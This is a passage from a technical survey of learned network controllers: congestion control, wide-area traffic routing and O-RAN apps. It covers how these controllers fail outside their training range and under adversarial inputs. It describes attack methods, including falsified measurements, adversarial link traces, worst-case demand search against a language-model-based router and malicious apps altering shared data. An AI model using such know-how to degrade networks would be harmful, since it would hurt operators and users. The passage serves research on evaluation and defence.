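Learned rules are attractive because fixed ones waste capacity. According to *Fair-Aurora* (2026), Cubic, a fixed rule, uses as little as 60–70% of the available capacity on wireless links whose capacity varies. Aurora, a learned controller that Jay and colleagues presented in 2019, used 93% on such a link, nearly 30 percentage points more than Cubic.

Aurora replaces the whole rule with a neural network. At each step, the neural network takes in three statistics about the connection for each of the last ten steps and outputs a change in the sending rate. Like Pensieve, it is trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Its reward rises with throughput and falls with delay and loss. The simulated network has only one sender, one receiver and one link, whose bandwidth, delay, loss rate and buffer size vary between training runs.

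Orca, from 2020, keeps Cubic and corrects it. Cubic adjusts the window with every acknowledgement, and at regular intervals a neural network rescales the result:

window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window

The neural network's output a lies between −1 and 1, so it can shrink Cubic's window to a quarter of its size or enlarge it fourfold. The reward is roughly throughput minus a penalty for loss, all divided by delay.

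### Outside the training range

Early tests of the two controllers mostly sent a single flow over a single path. Giacomoni (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Congestion Control*, also ran competing flows and varied the buffer size. On small buffers, Orca sent so aggressively that it had to resend up to a thousand times as many packets as Cubic.

Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, extended this work to 6,270 flows on emulated networks. They left out Aurora, which had already performed poorly, and compared Orca with two newer learned controllers, Sage and Astraea. In their hardest test, they changed the bandwidth (1 to 100 Mbps) and base delay (20 to 200 ms) at random every ten seconds. Cubic used the most capacity, with BBRv3, the latest version of BBR, slightly behind. Astraea used less than half of what was available, and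 Sage did worst. Orca's sending rate collapsed when the base delay jumped, and Orca did not respond when more bandwidth became available.

Orca and Astraea both rely on the lowest round-trip time seen so far, so they treat the extra delay of a longer route as queueing delay. This is a concept shift, as the first section uses the term, because the same reading now calls for a different action. They could not have learned the difference in training, since base delay never changed during a training run.

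When Mazilu and colleagues fixed the base delay at 100 ms and added random losses of up to 5%, the rates of two hand-designed rules, Cubic and BBRv3, collapsed. The three learned controllers did slightly better than before, but their rates were still lower than that of PCC Vivace, which adjusts its rate by continual trial and error without a neural network.

Both problems also appear under more natural changes, on satellite links. Satellites in low Earth orbit move quickly, so the path to them keeps changing length and sometimes breaks briefly. *An Experimental Study of Congestion Control in LEO Satellite Networks* (Mazilu, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) emulated six such paths. Astraea used between 44% and 79% of the capacity, depending on the path, while BBRv3 used about 90% on every path. BBRv3 also misreads a longer route, but it discards its minimum RTT after ten seconds and recovers.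 Cubic used between 44% and 95%, and did worse than Astraea on the two paths with the most frequent interruptions.

A learned controller used outside its training range can also harm other users. Astraea's reward includes fairness, and two Astraea flows share a link almost equally at the base delays it was trained on, 10 to 140 ms. At 160 to 200 ms they still fill the link but share it unequally. Tian, Liao and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury*. Jury's neural network takes only changes in delay and loss as input, not the bandwidth itself, so a faster link does not produce unfamiliar inputs. A similar change of input fixed the queue model in the first section. Jury's developers found that it stayed fair far beyond its training range, but Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis could not test it because its code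 was not public.

### Discarding models that disagree

Tests like these can cover only the conditions somebody thought to run. Formal verification instead proves statements about every input within stated ranges. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, use it to choose among several trained copies of a model. They assume that good decisions resemble one another, while bad ones are bad in different ways, so copies that agree on unfamiliar inputs are probably right. The procedure is as follows:

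1. Train several copies that differ only in their random starting point, and keep those that do well on familiar conditions.
2. Choose the ranges of input values to cover, including values that training never produced.
3. For each pair of copies, ask a verifier whether any input in those ranges makes their outputs differ by at least α. The verifier either returns such an input or proves that there is none. Raising α after a yes and lowering it after a no closes in on the largest possible disagreement.
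4. Average each copy's largest disagreements with the others, discard the quarter of copies with the highest averages, and repeat until the remaining scores are similar.

Amir and colleagues selected 16 Aurora agents that did well in training, where the starting rate was 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity. Only seven of them also did well under unfamiliar conditions, which combined a small buffer with starting rates of up to eight times the capacity. The selection procedure removed all nine that failed and four of the good ones, leaving three. Three agents picked at random would all have been good about 6% of the time, so this result alone could be luck. Luck is unlikely, though, because the procedure also removed every bad model in a second batch of Aurora agents and in three other tasks.

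The verifier needs a lot of computation. The Aurora tests took 24,000 queries, and 12 of them were still unfinished at the 12-hour limit. Searches that need less computation did nearly as well. A standard gradient search, which follows the slope of the disagreement uphill, found the same maximum as the verifier for 104 of the 120 pairs in the first batch. Selection based on its results kept a bad agent under one of three rules for discarding models. In the second batch, selection based on an even simpler search kept no bad agents.

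A more basic limit is that the verifier proves how far two models can differ, but not whether either is right. All the agents were trained in the same simulator with the same reward, so they could share a mistake, as Orca and Astraea do about longer routes. Good models may also disagree, as Rotman and colleagues suspected of their copies of Pensieve.

### Putting certificates into training

A second approach checks one model against a written requirement during training. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to Orca. The later version of the system is called *Canopy*, but the results below are for the 2024 version.

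A certificate is a proof that, for every input in some range, the controller's action stays within allowed limits. To build one, the verifier passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. It stores each range as a centre c and a half-width e. A layer with weights M turns these into

c′ = Mc, e′ = |M|e

where |M| contains the weights without their signs. For example, if one input lies in 0.4–0.6 and another in 0.1–0.3, a unit that computes twice the first minus the second has centre 0.8 and half-width 0.3, so its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range that contains every action the network could take.

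The computed output range is often too wide because the method treats related values as independent. If a network computes x − x for x between 0 and 1, the output is always 0, but the method gives a range of −1 to 1. Splitting the input range into 50 equal slices narrows the output range to ±0.02 for each slice. Yang and colleagues used five slices in training and 50 in testing.

They certified two kinds of property:

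- Performance: if queueing delay has recently been high (in the top quarter of its normalised range), the controller must not widen the window. If it has been in the bottom quarter, the controller must not narrow it.
- Robustness: an error of up to 5% in the observed delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

Suppose delay is high, the last window was 90 packets, Cubic now proposes 100, and the network's output lies between −0.2 and 0.1. The new window would be between 76 and 115 packets. Part of that range exceeds the last window of 90, so the verifier issues no certificate. A plain failure would give the network little to learn from, so the verifier gives partial credit equal to the share of the range at or below 90, here 36%. Training maximises a weighted sum of Orca's usual reward (75%) and this credit (25%).

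The trained controller does not satisfy the properties everywhere. Averaged over time on the test traces, the verifier certified 54–69% of slices for high delay (24–44% for Orca) and 67–75% for low delay (14–43% for Orca). It certified all 50 slices at once in 50–71% of steps. For robustness, it did so in 44–70% of steps, compared with fewer than 5% for Orca. The ranges are too wide, so a slice without a certificate may still be safe.

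These percentages reflect only changes in delay, with the other inputs fixed at their values at that moment of the test, so they don't cover all the conditions the controller might meet. Each property also concerns a single step, so no certificate guarantees good utilisation over a whole transfer. A longer route still looks like high delay, so requiring the controller never to widen its window when delay is high could make the mistake of Orca and Astraea part of the guarantee.

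The performance property cut the delay of the slowest 5% of packets by 29–78% on deep buffers. Utilisation was at most 7.5% lower than Orca's, on real traces with deep buffers, and up to 5% higher on shallow buffers. Training with five slices ran at about a fifth of the speed of Orca's training. With random errors of up to 5% in the delay reading, Orca's utilisation fell by as much as 18%, while that of a controller trained for robustness fell by at most 2%.

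### An adversary that falsifies measurements

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, found that learned controllers fared better than hand-designed ones under hostile conditions, contrary to the usual worry. Their adversary, like that of Gilad and colleagues, is a second learning agent. In feature-level tests it falsifies a number that the controller reads, and in environment-level tests it changes the capacity of the link.

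At first, Chen and colleagues rewarded the adversary for reducing the controller's reward. This made results hard to compare, because some controllers lost utilisation but also had shorter queues, a trade-off that is not clearly a failure. They then rewarded the adversary for low utilisation and penalised it whenever queueing delay fell below the controller's normal level.

The feature-level adversary falsified the minimum RTT by up to 5% or up to 50%. Besides BBR, the hand-designed controllers included Vegas, which uses delay to detect queues. The table shows average utilisation on 14 simulated traces.

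| Controller | No attack | Error up to 5% | Error up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 81.4% | 80.5% | 73.7% |
| Canopy | 94.3% | 94.2% | 91.7% |
| BBR | 81.5% | 76.9% | 66.8% |
| Vegas | 70.9% | 70.8% | 60.3% |

On three traces from real mobile networks, an error of up to 50% led to losses of 4 percentage points for Orca, 1 for Canopy, 7 for BBR and 11 for Vegas.

This test favours the learned controllers for a reason unrelated to learning. Orca and Canopy both run on top of Cubic, which does not use the minimum RTT, so a false value affects only the part that rescales Cubic's window. Plain Cubic would have been unaffected, and Chen and colleagues left it out because it ignores the signal under attack. They describe the test as a diagnosis, since a real attacker would have to tamper with the sender's own measurements.

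Canopy's longer queues also give it an advantage, because a controller that always keeps packets waiting is less likely to leave the link idle. Without an attack, its average queueing delay was 19 ms, compared with 4 ms for Orca.

### An adversary that controls the link

In the environment-level tests, the adversary sets the link's capacity at each step to anything from 1 to 96 Mbps. An early version of the adversary jumped between the extremes, so Chen and colleagues limited the average change between steps to 48 Mbps. This limit is loose, because a capacity drawn at random at every step would change by only about 32 Mbps on average.

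They trained one adversary against each of six controllers and kept the trace that reduced the target controller's performance most. Then they ran every controller on all six traces. LP is a low-priority controller that reduces its sending rate at the first sign of delay, and Illinois uses both loss and delay as congestion signals. The table gives utilisation, with the drop from random traces in brackets, in percentage points.

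| Controller | Random traces | Trace built against it | Worst of the six traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 95.6% | 85.5% (10.1) | 83.5% (12.1) |
| Canopy | 89.7% | 82.7% (7.0) | 82.7% (7.0) |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 86.8% (7.7) | 75.7% (18.8) |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% (16.7) | 48.4% (16.7) |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 83.6% (15.1) | 80.3% (18.4) |
| LP | 85.6% | 75.4% (10.2) | 56.0% (29.6) |

The main result is in the last column, where the learned controllers lost 7 and 12 points and the others lost 17 to 30. The pattern is much weaker on the traces built against each controller, where Cubic lost less than Orca, and LP lost about the same. Cubic's worst trace was the one built against Vegas, so the adversary trained on Cubic missed a much more damaging attack. The search may have missed better attacks on Orca and Canopy too, so all the losses are best read as minimums.

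Utilisation also doesn't capture all of the damage. On the trace built against Orca, its queueing delay rose from 13 to 62 ms, which would harm a video call more than the lost capacity. This comparison did not include BBR, which had used about 90% of the capacity on every satellite path.

On the trace built against Canopy, the windows of Orca and Canopy changed more than six times as much from step to step as those of the other four controllers. Chen and colleagues had expected the learned controllers to hold up because they adjust the window more smoothly. Instead, the learned controllers widened the window when capacity rose and narrowed it when capacity fell, while Cubic followed capacity only loosely. LP did badly because its delay signal lags. On the trace built against LP, capacity rose and fell repeatedly, and each wave left a slightly longer queue, until the delay crossed LP's threshold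 and LP cut its window sharply, sometimes just as capacity was returning. Orca used 93% of the capacity on the same trace.

An attacker could imitate these traces by sending bursts of traffic over the same link. The adversary built each trace by reacting to its target, but the recorded trace often did more harm to other controllers than to that target, so an attacker might not need to observe the sender. The attacker would need enough traffic to fill almost the whole link when the trace's bandwidth is lowest.

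### Were the conditions unfamiliar?

Yang and colleagues trained Canopy on links with constant capacities between 6 and 192 Mbps, base delays between 4 and 400 ms and buffers of two BDPs. Chen and colleagues' adversary varied capacity between 1 and 96 Mbps, with a fixed link delay of 10 ms and buffers of two BDPs. Canopy could have met all of these settings in training except capacities below 6 Mbps, which make up about a twentieth of the adversary's range. The rapid changes in capacity were new, because each training link had a constant capacity. Orca's original training links were also fairly stable. The results are therefore evidence about unfamiliar sequences of mostly familiar conditions.

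The feature-level tests use conditions even closer to those Canopy was developed under. Their traces come from the Canopy study, whose designers seem to have used them to choose Canopy's settings.

Chen and colleagues kept base delay constant in their tests, although changes in it had hurt learned controllers most. They expect link delay to matter less than bandwidth and leave it to future work, but the emulations of Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis and the satellite tests suggest otherwise. Those studies changed conditions at random or along real orbits, but an attacker who controlled a router on the path could choose when to change the delay by holding packets back for a while. Orca or Astraea would treat the added delay as queuing, and one early period without it would be enough to set a minimum that made every later round trip seem slow. BBR would discard that minimum within ten seconds.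 The evidence so far suggests that learned controllers handle sudden changes in capacity rather well but changes in base delay badly.

### Training on the adversary's traces

Chen and colleagues also trained Orca further, drawing on the adversary's traces 20% of the time. On the trace built against the original Orca, utilisation rose from 85.5% to 91.7% and queueing delay fell from 62 to 58 ms. On random traces, utilisation fell by about one percentage point. On Canopy's simulated traces, utilisation rose by one percentage point, but queueing delay grew by nearly half, from 14 to 21 ms.

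The gain from retraining depends heavily on the share of adversarial traces in the training data. With 10% adversarial traces, the retrained Orca did worse than the original on both random and adversarial traces. With 80%, it reached 90% on the adversarial trace but only 34% on random ones. With only adversarial traces, it reached just 57% even on the adversarial trace. Chen and colleagues chose 20% after seeing these results. They do not report testing the retrained controller against a new adversary, which might have found new weaknesses.

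Some of the reported figures also conflict. After retraining with 20% adversarial traces, Orca's utilisation on random traces is 94.7% in the main results but 90.8% in the comparison of mixtures. The original Orca used 81% of the capacity on 14 of Canopy's 18 simulated traces in the feature-level test, but 94% on the simulated traces in the retraining test. If the 94% covers all 18 traces, the other four would need an average utilisation above 100%. This 13-point gap is larger than any loss the adversary caused Orca.

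## Wide-area traffic routing: searching for the worst demand

Congestion control sets each sender's rate, but not the route its packets take. In a wide-area network (WAN), such as the private network that connects Google's or Microsoft's data centres, a central controller chooses routes for all the traffic together, typically every five minutes. Engineers call this traffic engineering.

The controller starts from a demand matrix D, a table whose entry Dₛₜ is the amount of traffic that site s wants to send to site t. Each pair of sites has a few preset paths, often the four or eight shortest. For each path p, the controller sets a split ratio xₚ, the share of the pair's traffic that takes that path. The load on a link e is then

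fₑ = Σ Dₛₜ · xₚ, summed over all paths p that cross e

The maximum link utilisation (MLU) is the largest value of fₑ/cₑ in the network, where fₑ is the traffic on link e and cₑ is the link's capacity. A low MLU leaves spare capacity for failures and sudden increases in traffic. Some operators maximise the total traffic the network carries instead of minimising MLU.

Suppose links X and Y can each carry 10 units. Demand A, of 8 units, can use either link, and demand B, of 2 units, can use only X. Sending 37.5% of A over X puts 5 units on each link, so both run at 50%, the lowest possible maximum link utilization (MLU). If B then jumps to 9 units and the split stays the same, X receives 3 + 9 = 12 units, or 120% of its capacity, and has to drop 2 of them. Sending all of A over Y would have kept X at 90% and Y at 80%.

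A controller without machine learning can make the same mistake. The usual method forecasts the next demand matrix, then solves an optimisation problem called a linear program to find the best splits for that forecast. If the forecast for B is 2, the solver returns 37.5%.

### How DOTE and Teal choose the splits

*A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (Perry, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) introduces DOTE, which does not forecast demand. Its neural network reads the last 12 demand matrices and outputs the splits. During training, DOTE computes the MLU those splits would have caused on the next matrix and adjusts the neural network's weights to reduce it. This does not need reinforcement learning, because DOTE can calculate each split's effect on the MLU directly from the formula. In the example, at a = 50%, X is the busier link, and moving one percentage point of A to Y lowers the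 MLU by 0.8 points. When a is below 37.5%, Y is busier and the adjustment goes the other way.

Training a model to minimize average MLU can leave it unprepared even for common jumps in demand. Suppose B jumps from 2 to 9 in some intervals, and earlier traffic gives no warning. While less than 37.5% of A goes to X, moving a little more of it there lowers the MLU in ordinary intervals and raises it by the same amount during jumps. The average MLU is therefore lowest at 37.5% as long as jumps occur in fewer than half of the intervals. A perfectly trained model would choose that split whether B never jumped or jumped in 40% of intervals, and every jump would overload X.

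Perry and colleagues prove that their method, DOTE, converges to the best possible average MLU, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The proof also assumes that every recent traffic history is as likely in use as in training, so it doesn't cover distribution shift. On months of real traffic from two research networks and Microsoft's WAN, DOTE performed nearly as well as an optimiser given the next traffic matrix in advance. Its MLU was up to 25% better than other methods' in the median case and up to 170% better at the 99th percentile.

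Teal, by Xu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *TEAL*, addresses a different problem, the time that solvers need. On a network with 1,739 sites, a commercial solver took 5.5 hours for a single matrix. Teal takes the current demand matrix as given and approximates the solver's answer in about a second:

1. A graph neural network represents every link and every path as a node and connects each path to the links it crosses. The nodes exchange information over several rounds, so the summary of each path comes to reflect how contested its links are.
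2. For each pair of sites separately, a small neural network turns the summaries of the pair's four paths into four split ratios. Reinforcement learning trains both networks, with the total traffic carried as the reward.
3. ADMM, a classical optimisation method, runs for two to five rounds to reduce any overloads that remain.

### Tests with changed traffic and broken links

Perry and colleagues tested DOTE on noisy traffic by multiplying each demand by its own random factor between 0.65 and 1.35. On GÉANT, the European research network, DOTE's MLU stayed within 3.8% of the optimum. This is a mild test, because independent changes partly cancel on a link that carries many demands. DOTE also stayed within a few per cent of the optimum on average over four weeks without retraining.

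Xu and colleagues tested Teal with larger fluctuations in demand, labelled 2, 5, 10 and 20 times. These factors multiply the variance of the usual change from one interval to the next, so even the largest noise is only about 4.5 times the typical size of that change. Teal carried the most traffic of any method at 10 times. At 20 times it fell 2.3% behind LP-top, a heuristic that optimises the largest 10% of demands and sends the rest along their shortest paths. The score includes traffic lost while each method is computing, so Teal benefits from its speed as well as from how it splits traffic. Xu and colleagues warn that Teal does well by essentially "overfitting" the network's layout, capacities and demand pattern.

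*FIGRET* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) changed DOTE's training to prepare for bursts by adding a penalty for concentrating a pair's traffic on a few paths. The penalty is stricter for pairs whose traffic has varied more in the past. On two networks with bursty traffic, FIGRET had 41% and 54% fewer severe congestion events than DOTE, and a slightly lower average MLU.

Their small example also shows the weakness of relying on past bursts. Links of capacity 2 join three sites. The demands from site 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3 are normally 1 each, but any of them may burst to 4. The table gives the MLU.

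| Splits | Normal traffic | Burst from 2 to 3 | Burst from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic takes the direct link | 50% | 200% | 200% |
| Every pair sends half through the third site | 75% | 150% | 150% |
| Only the pair 2–3 splits its traffic | 69% | 125% | 219% |

The routing in the last row is best if only the demand from 2 to 3 bursts. If a previously calm pair bursts instead, the result is worse than with no protection, because the rerouted traffic from 2 to 3 uses link capacity that the new burst needs. Past variance is therefore a poor guide if the traffic pattern changes or an attacker picks the pair.

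*LMTE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained language model to route traffic. Small neural networks convert recent traffic matrices and the network layout into inputs that resemble the model's word representations, and another small neural network turns the model's output into traffic splits. The language model's weights stay fixed. A written prompt describes the task and can include information such as a link failure.

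To measure natural drift, Yuan and colleagues trained LMTE and FIGRET on one quarter of each traffic record and tested them on the last 15%. The table shows how much worse each model did than when it was trained on the first three quarters together. Abilene is a US research network, and CERNET is a Chinese one.

| Training data | Abilene (LMTE / FIGRET) | CERNET (LMTE / FIGRET) | GÉANT (LMTE / FIGRET) |
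|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 6.9% / 10.5% | 7.8% / 10.6% | 15.3% / 20.8% |
| Second quarter | 4.7% / 7.6% | 6.5% / 9.1% | 16.7% / 30.6% |
| Third quarter | 3.8% / 8.5% | 3.2% / 16.7% | 2.5% / 5.8% |

LMTE lost less in every case. But each model had only a third as much data as the model it was compared with, so the losses reflect both drift and the smaller training set. The smaller training set may be why FIGRET did worst on CERNET with the most recent data.

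Yuan and colleagues also report that LMTE outperformed FIGRET by up to 19% on GÉANT when links failed, and that demand fluctuations of up to 30 times reduced LMTE's performance by no more than 5%. They call these scenarios unseen, but they inserted random link failures and traffic bursts into LMTE's training with a probability of 10%. The comparison with FIGRET is fair only if its training also included such failures and bursts.

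### Searching for the largest gap

None of these tests looked for the demands that hurt most. An analyser does this by solving

maximise OPT(D) − H(D) over all allowed demand matrices D

where OPT(D) is the traffic that the best possible routing carries and H(D) is the traffic that the system under test carries.

*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaOpt, which searches for the worst demands for hand-made rules. One such rule is demand pinning, which Microsoft uses in production. It sends every demand at or below a threshold along its shortest path and optimises only the rest. Suppose links 1→2 and 2→3 can carry 100 units each, and a separate, longer route from 1 to 3 can carry 50. The demands are 100 from 1 to 2, 100 from 2 to 3 and 50 from 1 to 3. With a threshold of 50, the smallest demand goes through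 site 2 and takes 50 units of capacity from each of the others, so the network carries 150 units. The best routing sends that demand along the longer route and carries 250.

Such cases are hard to find at scale because OPT and H are themselves optimisation problems. MetaOpt replaces each with a set of conditions that hold only at its optimum, which leaves a single problem that a standard solver can handle. This method requires a mathematical description of the rule. Verifiers like those used on Aurora can handle a small neural network, but MetaOpt can't express Teal's combination of neural networks and repair rounds.

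In *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems* (2024), Namyar, Schapira and colleagues analysed learned systems without a precise model of every component. They found that a state-of-the-art learned pipeline for traffic engineering could perform six times worse than the optimum, a much larger gap than its designers had found.

LENS needs even less access. Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, trained a reinforcement-learning agent to edit a demand matrix step by step, much as the adversaries in the congestion-control tests changed a link. After an edit, LENS runs the system under test and an exact solver, and rewards the agent with the gap. An agent that can change every entry at once tends to spoil its own progress, so LENS works in stages. For each entry i of the matrix it computes

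importance of i = current gap − average gap when entry i takes other values

It freezes the entries with high importance and lets the agent keep searching the rest. With these stages, the agent found gaps 50% to 1,000% larger than it did without them.

Alizadeh and colleagues trained LMTE and Teal on 20,000 artificial matrices for Google's 12-site B4 network, and both exceeded 99.5% accuracy on held-out matrices. They then ran LENS twice on each system, once restricting the search to matrices with no single demand above the largest in the training data and no total demand above the largest total there. The table gives the gaps as a share of the network's total link capacity, along with MetaOpt's results for demand pinning and for POP, a heuristic that divides capacity and demands into parts and solves each part separately.

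| System | Network | Any demands | Within training limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMTE | B4, 12 sites | 57.5% | 15.4% |
| Teal | B4, 12 sites | 64.7% | 9.4% |
| Demand pinning | Cogentco, 197 sites | 33.9% | Not applicable |
| POP | Cogentco, 197 sites | 20% | Not applicable |

The gaps are at least as large when measured against the traffic the best routing carries instead of total capacity. In the worked example, the fixed split drops 2 units, which is 10% of the total capacity of 20 but 12% of the 17 units the best split carries. Every unit of traffic uses at least one link, so no routing can carry more than the total capacity. On its worst matrix, LMTE therefore carried at least 57.5% less traffic than the best routing.

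Most of the gap disappears when demands stay within the training limits, so much of it comes from extrapolation. The matrices that cause the remaining gaps are probably unfamiliar too. All the training matrices came from a gravity model, which makes the traffic between two sites proportional to the product of their sizes, while the restricted search could combine demands in ways that no gravity model would produce.

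In a further test, Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to assign processors to computing jobs and limited LENS to inputs closer to the training examples. The largest gap on ordinary test cases was 4 units of throughput, but LENS found gaps of more than 100.

These gaps are lower bounds on the worst case, as are the losses in the congestion-control tests. For LMTE within the training limits, the best of the simpler search methods found a gap of only about 5.5%, so an operator who relied on that method would have underestimated the gap almost threefold.

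### Are the gaps a reason to avoid learned routing?

Xu and colleagues consider completely unforeseen demands less of a concern in private cloud networks than in those of internet providers. They reason that bandwidth brokers smooth the traffic by collecting applications' requests and limiting their rates, and that the controller recomputes the splits every few minutes. This argument is good for copies of data sent between data centres, which can wait, but weaker for web pages, video and e-mail, because brokers can't manage ordinary customers' software. Perry and colleagues saw customer-facing demands on Microsoft's WAN exceed 100 times their average for extended periods. But a single large burst differs from the whole matrix that LENS assembles, and it is unknown how often natural traffic comes close to such a matrix.

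The other defence is that conventional heuristics also have large gaps, and operators use them anyway. When Namyar and colleagues limited MetaOpt to more realistic matrices, in which few pairs of sites communicate, the gaps for demand pinning and POP shrank by less than 1%. The gaps in the table don't show whether learned routing is worse, because the networks and the limits on demands differ. LENS matched MetaOpt's gap for demand pinning on B4, but that test capped each demand at half the average link capacity, and the unrestricted tests of LMTE and Teal did not.

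Heuristics and learned systems differ more clearly in how an operator can reduce a gap. MetaOpt's matrices showed that demand pinning fails when small demands take long paths, so Namyar and colleagues changed the rule to pin a demand only if its shortest path is short. This cut the gap by a factor of 12.5. The corresponding remedy for a learned system is to retrain it on the bad matrices, which can easily harm its performance on ordinary traffic, as Orca's results in the previous section show.

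Operators can also check a learned system's splits against another method's. Xu and colleagues suggest running LP-top beside Teal and switching if LP-top is consistently better. This is easier than in video or radio, because the controller already has the demand matrix and can calculate how much traffic each set of splits would carry before using either. However, LP-top took 191 seconds on the largest network, most of a five-minute interval. It is also a form of demand pinning, so it performs poorly on some matrices too. Namyar and colleagues found that running demand pinning and POP side by side did not reduce the worst gap, which means that some matrices are bad for both. Nobody has reported the same search for Teal combined with LP-top. With DOTE and LMTE, an operator can compare splits only after the interval, when the real demands are known.

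Even exact solvers can produce bad routes when their inputs are slightly off. Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering*, studied a large cloud network where several controllers each manage one part and estimate demands independently. For a quarter of site pairs, two controllers' estimates for the same period differed by more than 10%. A small change in a linear program's inputs can completely change its solution, so the controllers' routes conflicted and could overload links by more than 30%. Adding a quadratic penalty to the objective, which makes the traffic splits change gradually with demand, reduced this congestion by a factor of 14. Devraj and colleagues also say that few operators have deployed learned traffic engineering, because it generalises poorly and is hard to interpret.

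### Who could cause such a demand

LENS could raise or lower all 132 demands in the 12-site network, which nobody outside the operator can do. A cloud customer who rents many machines in two regions can send traffic between them, and a botnet can flood a service from outside. Both can only add traffic, and only to the pairs of sites they can reach. In the worked example, an attacker has to add 7 units, or 70% of a link's capacity, to make the network drop 2 units.

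A neighbouring network may be able to shift a WAN's demands without sending extra traffic. Perry and colleagues list route changes and outages among the causes of swings in customer-facing demand, because these make traffic enter the WAN at different sites. If a large network moved its traffic from one connection point to another, it would lower some demands and raise others.

An attacker also has to find a harmful traffic pattern, and an outsider can't submit trial matrices to the controller. The code for DOTE, Teal, FIGRET and LMTE is public, so an attacker could train a copy, but without the operator's traffic records the copy might have different weak points. An attack based on timing requires less knowledge. DOTE reads one hour of history when matrices arrive every five minutes, so an attacker could keep a demand low for an hour and then raise it sharply. A controller that relies on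 forecasts would be exposed to the same attack.

Insiders and accidents are the more likely causes of a harmful traffic matrix. The operator's own software could start a huge copying job at a bad time, or a faulty counter could misreport traffic. An intruder who could falsify the counters could give the controller any matrix. An exact solver would offer no protection, because it would compute the best routes for the false matrix instead of the real traffic.

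## Open radio access network apps: altered inputs and calibrated predictions

In an open radio access network (O-RAN), software from outside companies runs inside the operator's controllers and shares data with the other software there. In a wide-area network, by contrast, an intruder has to break into the operator's systems before falsifying the network's counters.

A traditional base station is closed equipment from a single manufacturer. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body, writes specifications that split it into parts with open interfaces, so that an operator can combine parts from several suppliers. They also add two controllers that run apps, many of them built on learned models:

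- The near-real-time controller runs xApps, which act within 10 milliseconds to one second. An xApp might detect interference or move phones between cells.
- The non-real-time controller runs rApps, which take longer than a second and often work over minutes or hours. An rApp might switch off lightly loaded cells to save power.

The apps read KPIs such as load, throughput and signal quality from shared databases, and some can also write to those databases. The specifications require each app to prove its identity with a signed certificate, and the operator assigns roles that limit what each app may read or change.

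Operators are now moving such apps into large networks. According to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026), the US operator Verizon plans to deploy Ericsson's controller nationwide this year. Verizon has already used it to run its own rApp, which automates handovers for wireless home broadband customers. It will also test and deploy rApps that detect anomalies in cells, explain their causes and correct them.

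It is unclear whether any operator or regulator has documented a failure of such an app caused by unfamiliar inputs. The evidence below comes from testbeds, emulators and public datasets. Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues (2022) interviewed several operators for *Wild Networks* and confirmed that operators keep their systems confidential, so a lack of public reports would be weak evidence that the apps work well.

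### Malicious apps that alter shared data

Three studies tested what happens when a malicious app overwrites the data that another app is about to read. This feature-level manipulation requires write access to the shared database.

The first target was an xApp that classifies interference in images of the radio signal. The base station then changes its modulation or frequency, or does nothing if the signal is clean. Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. On simulated 5G signals, changing each pixel by up to 4% reduced the classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to zero, compared with 33% for guessing. The base station then often reacted to the wrong type of interference, and more bits were lost. The experiment used a real controller with a simulated network.

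In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack on a testbed with real radio transmissions. One version of their classifier used signal images and the other used 60 KPI readings, and both decided only whether there was interference. The attack cut the image version's accuracy from 98% to 0% and the KPI version's from 97.9% to 3.7%. Distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the first one's smoothed probabilities, restored accuracy to 96% and 98.3%, respectively.

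*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who did not know the target's model. A malicious app observed the target's inputs and decisions, and the attacker trained a copy of the model on them. Computing a new alteration for each input usually took too long for the near-real-time controller, so the attack applied one fixed alteration to every input.

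Besides the interference classifier, they attacked a power-saving rApp. Each sector of their network has one coverage cell, which stays on, and two capacity cells for busy periods. The rApp reads the load of these cells and their neighbours and chooses which capacity cells to switch on or off. The table shows the effect of the fixed alteration, using the copy of each model that worked best at the largest size. Size is the maximum change to any input value, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1.

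| Size of alteration | Accuracy of interference classifier | Power-saving app takes a wrong action | Power-saving app takes the action the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.4% | 7% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 89.2% | 35% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 74.5% | 50% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 37.3% | 90% | 69% |

At size 0.1, the fixed alteration used by Gajjar and colleagues hardly affected the image classifier, while the 2024 attack left it with no correct answers. Gajjar and colleagues nevertheless describe their attack as on par with attacks that use full knowledge of the model. Their strong results need changes of up to half the scale, which a check on the data might detect.

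In an emulated network, the attack made the power-saving app switch off two of six capacity cells at peak time. Their users moved to the coverage cells, which became overloaded, and total throughput fell sharply. A simple rule that switches cells off when load is low would also fail if an attacker could halve the load readings. The results do not include a comparison with such a rule, so they show that false data is dangerous, but not that a learned app is more vulnerable to it than a simple rule.

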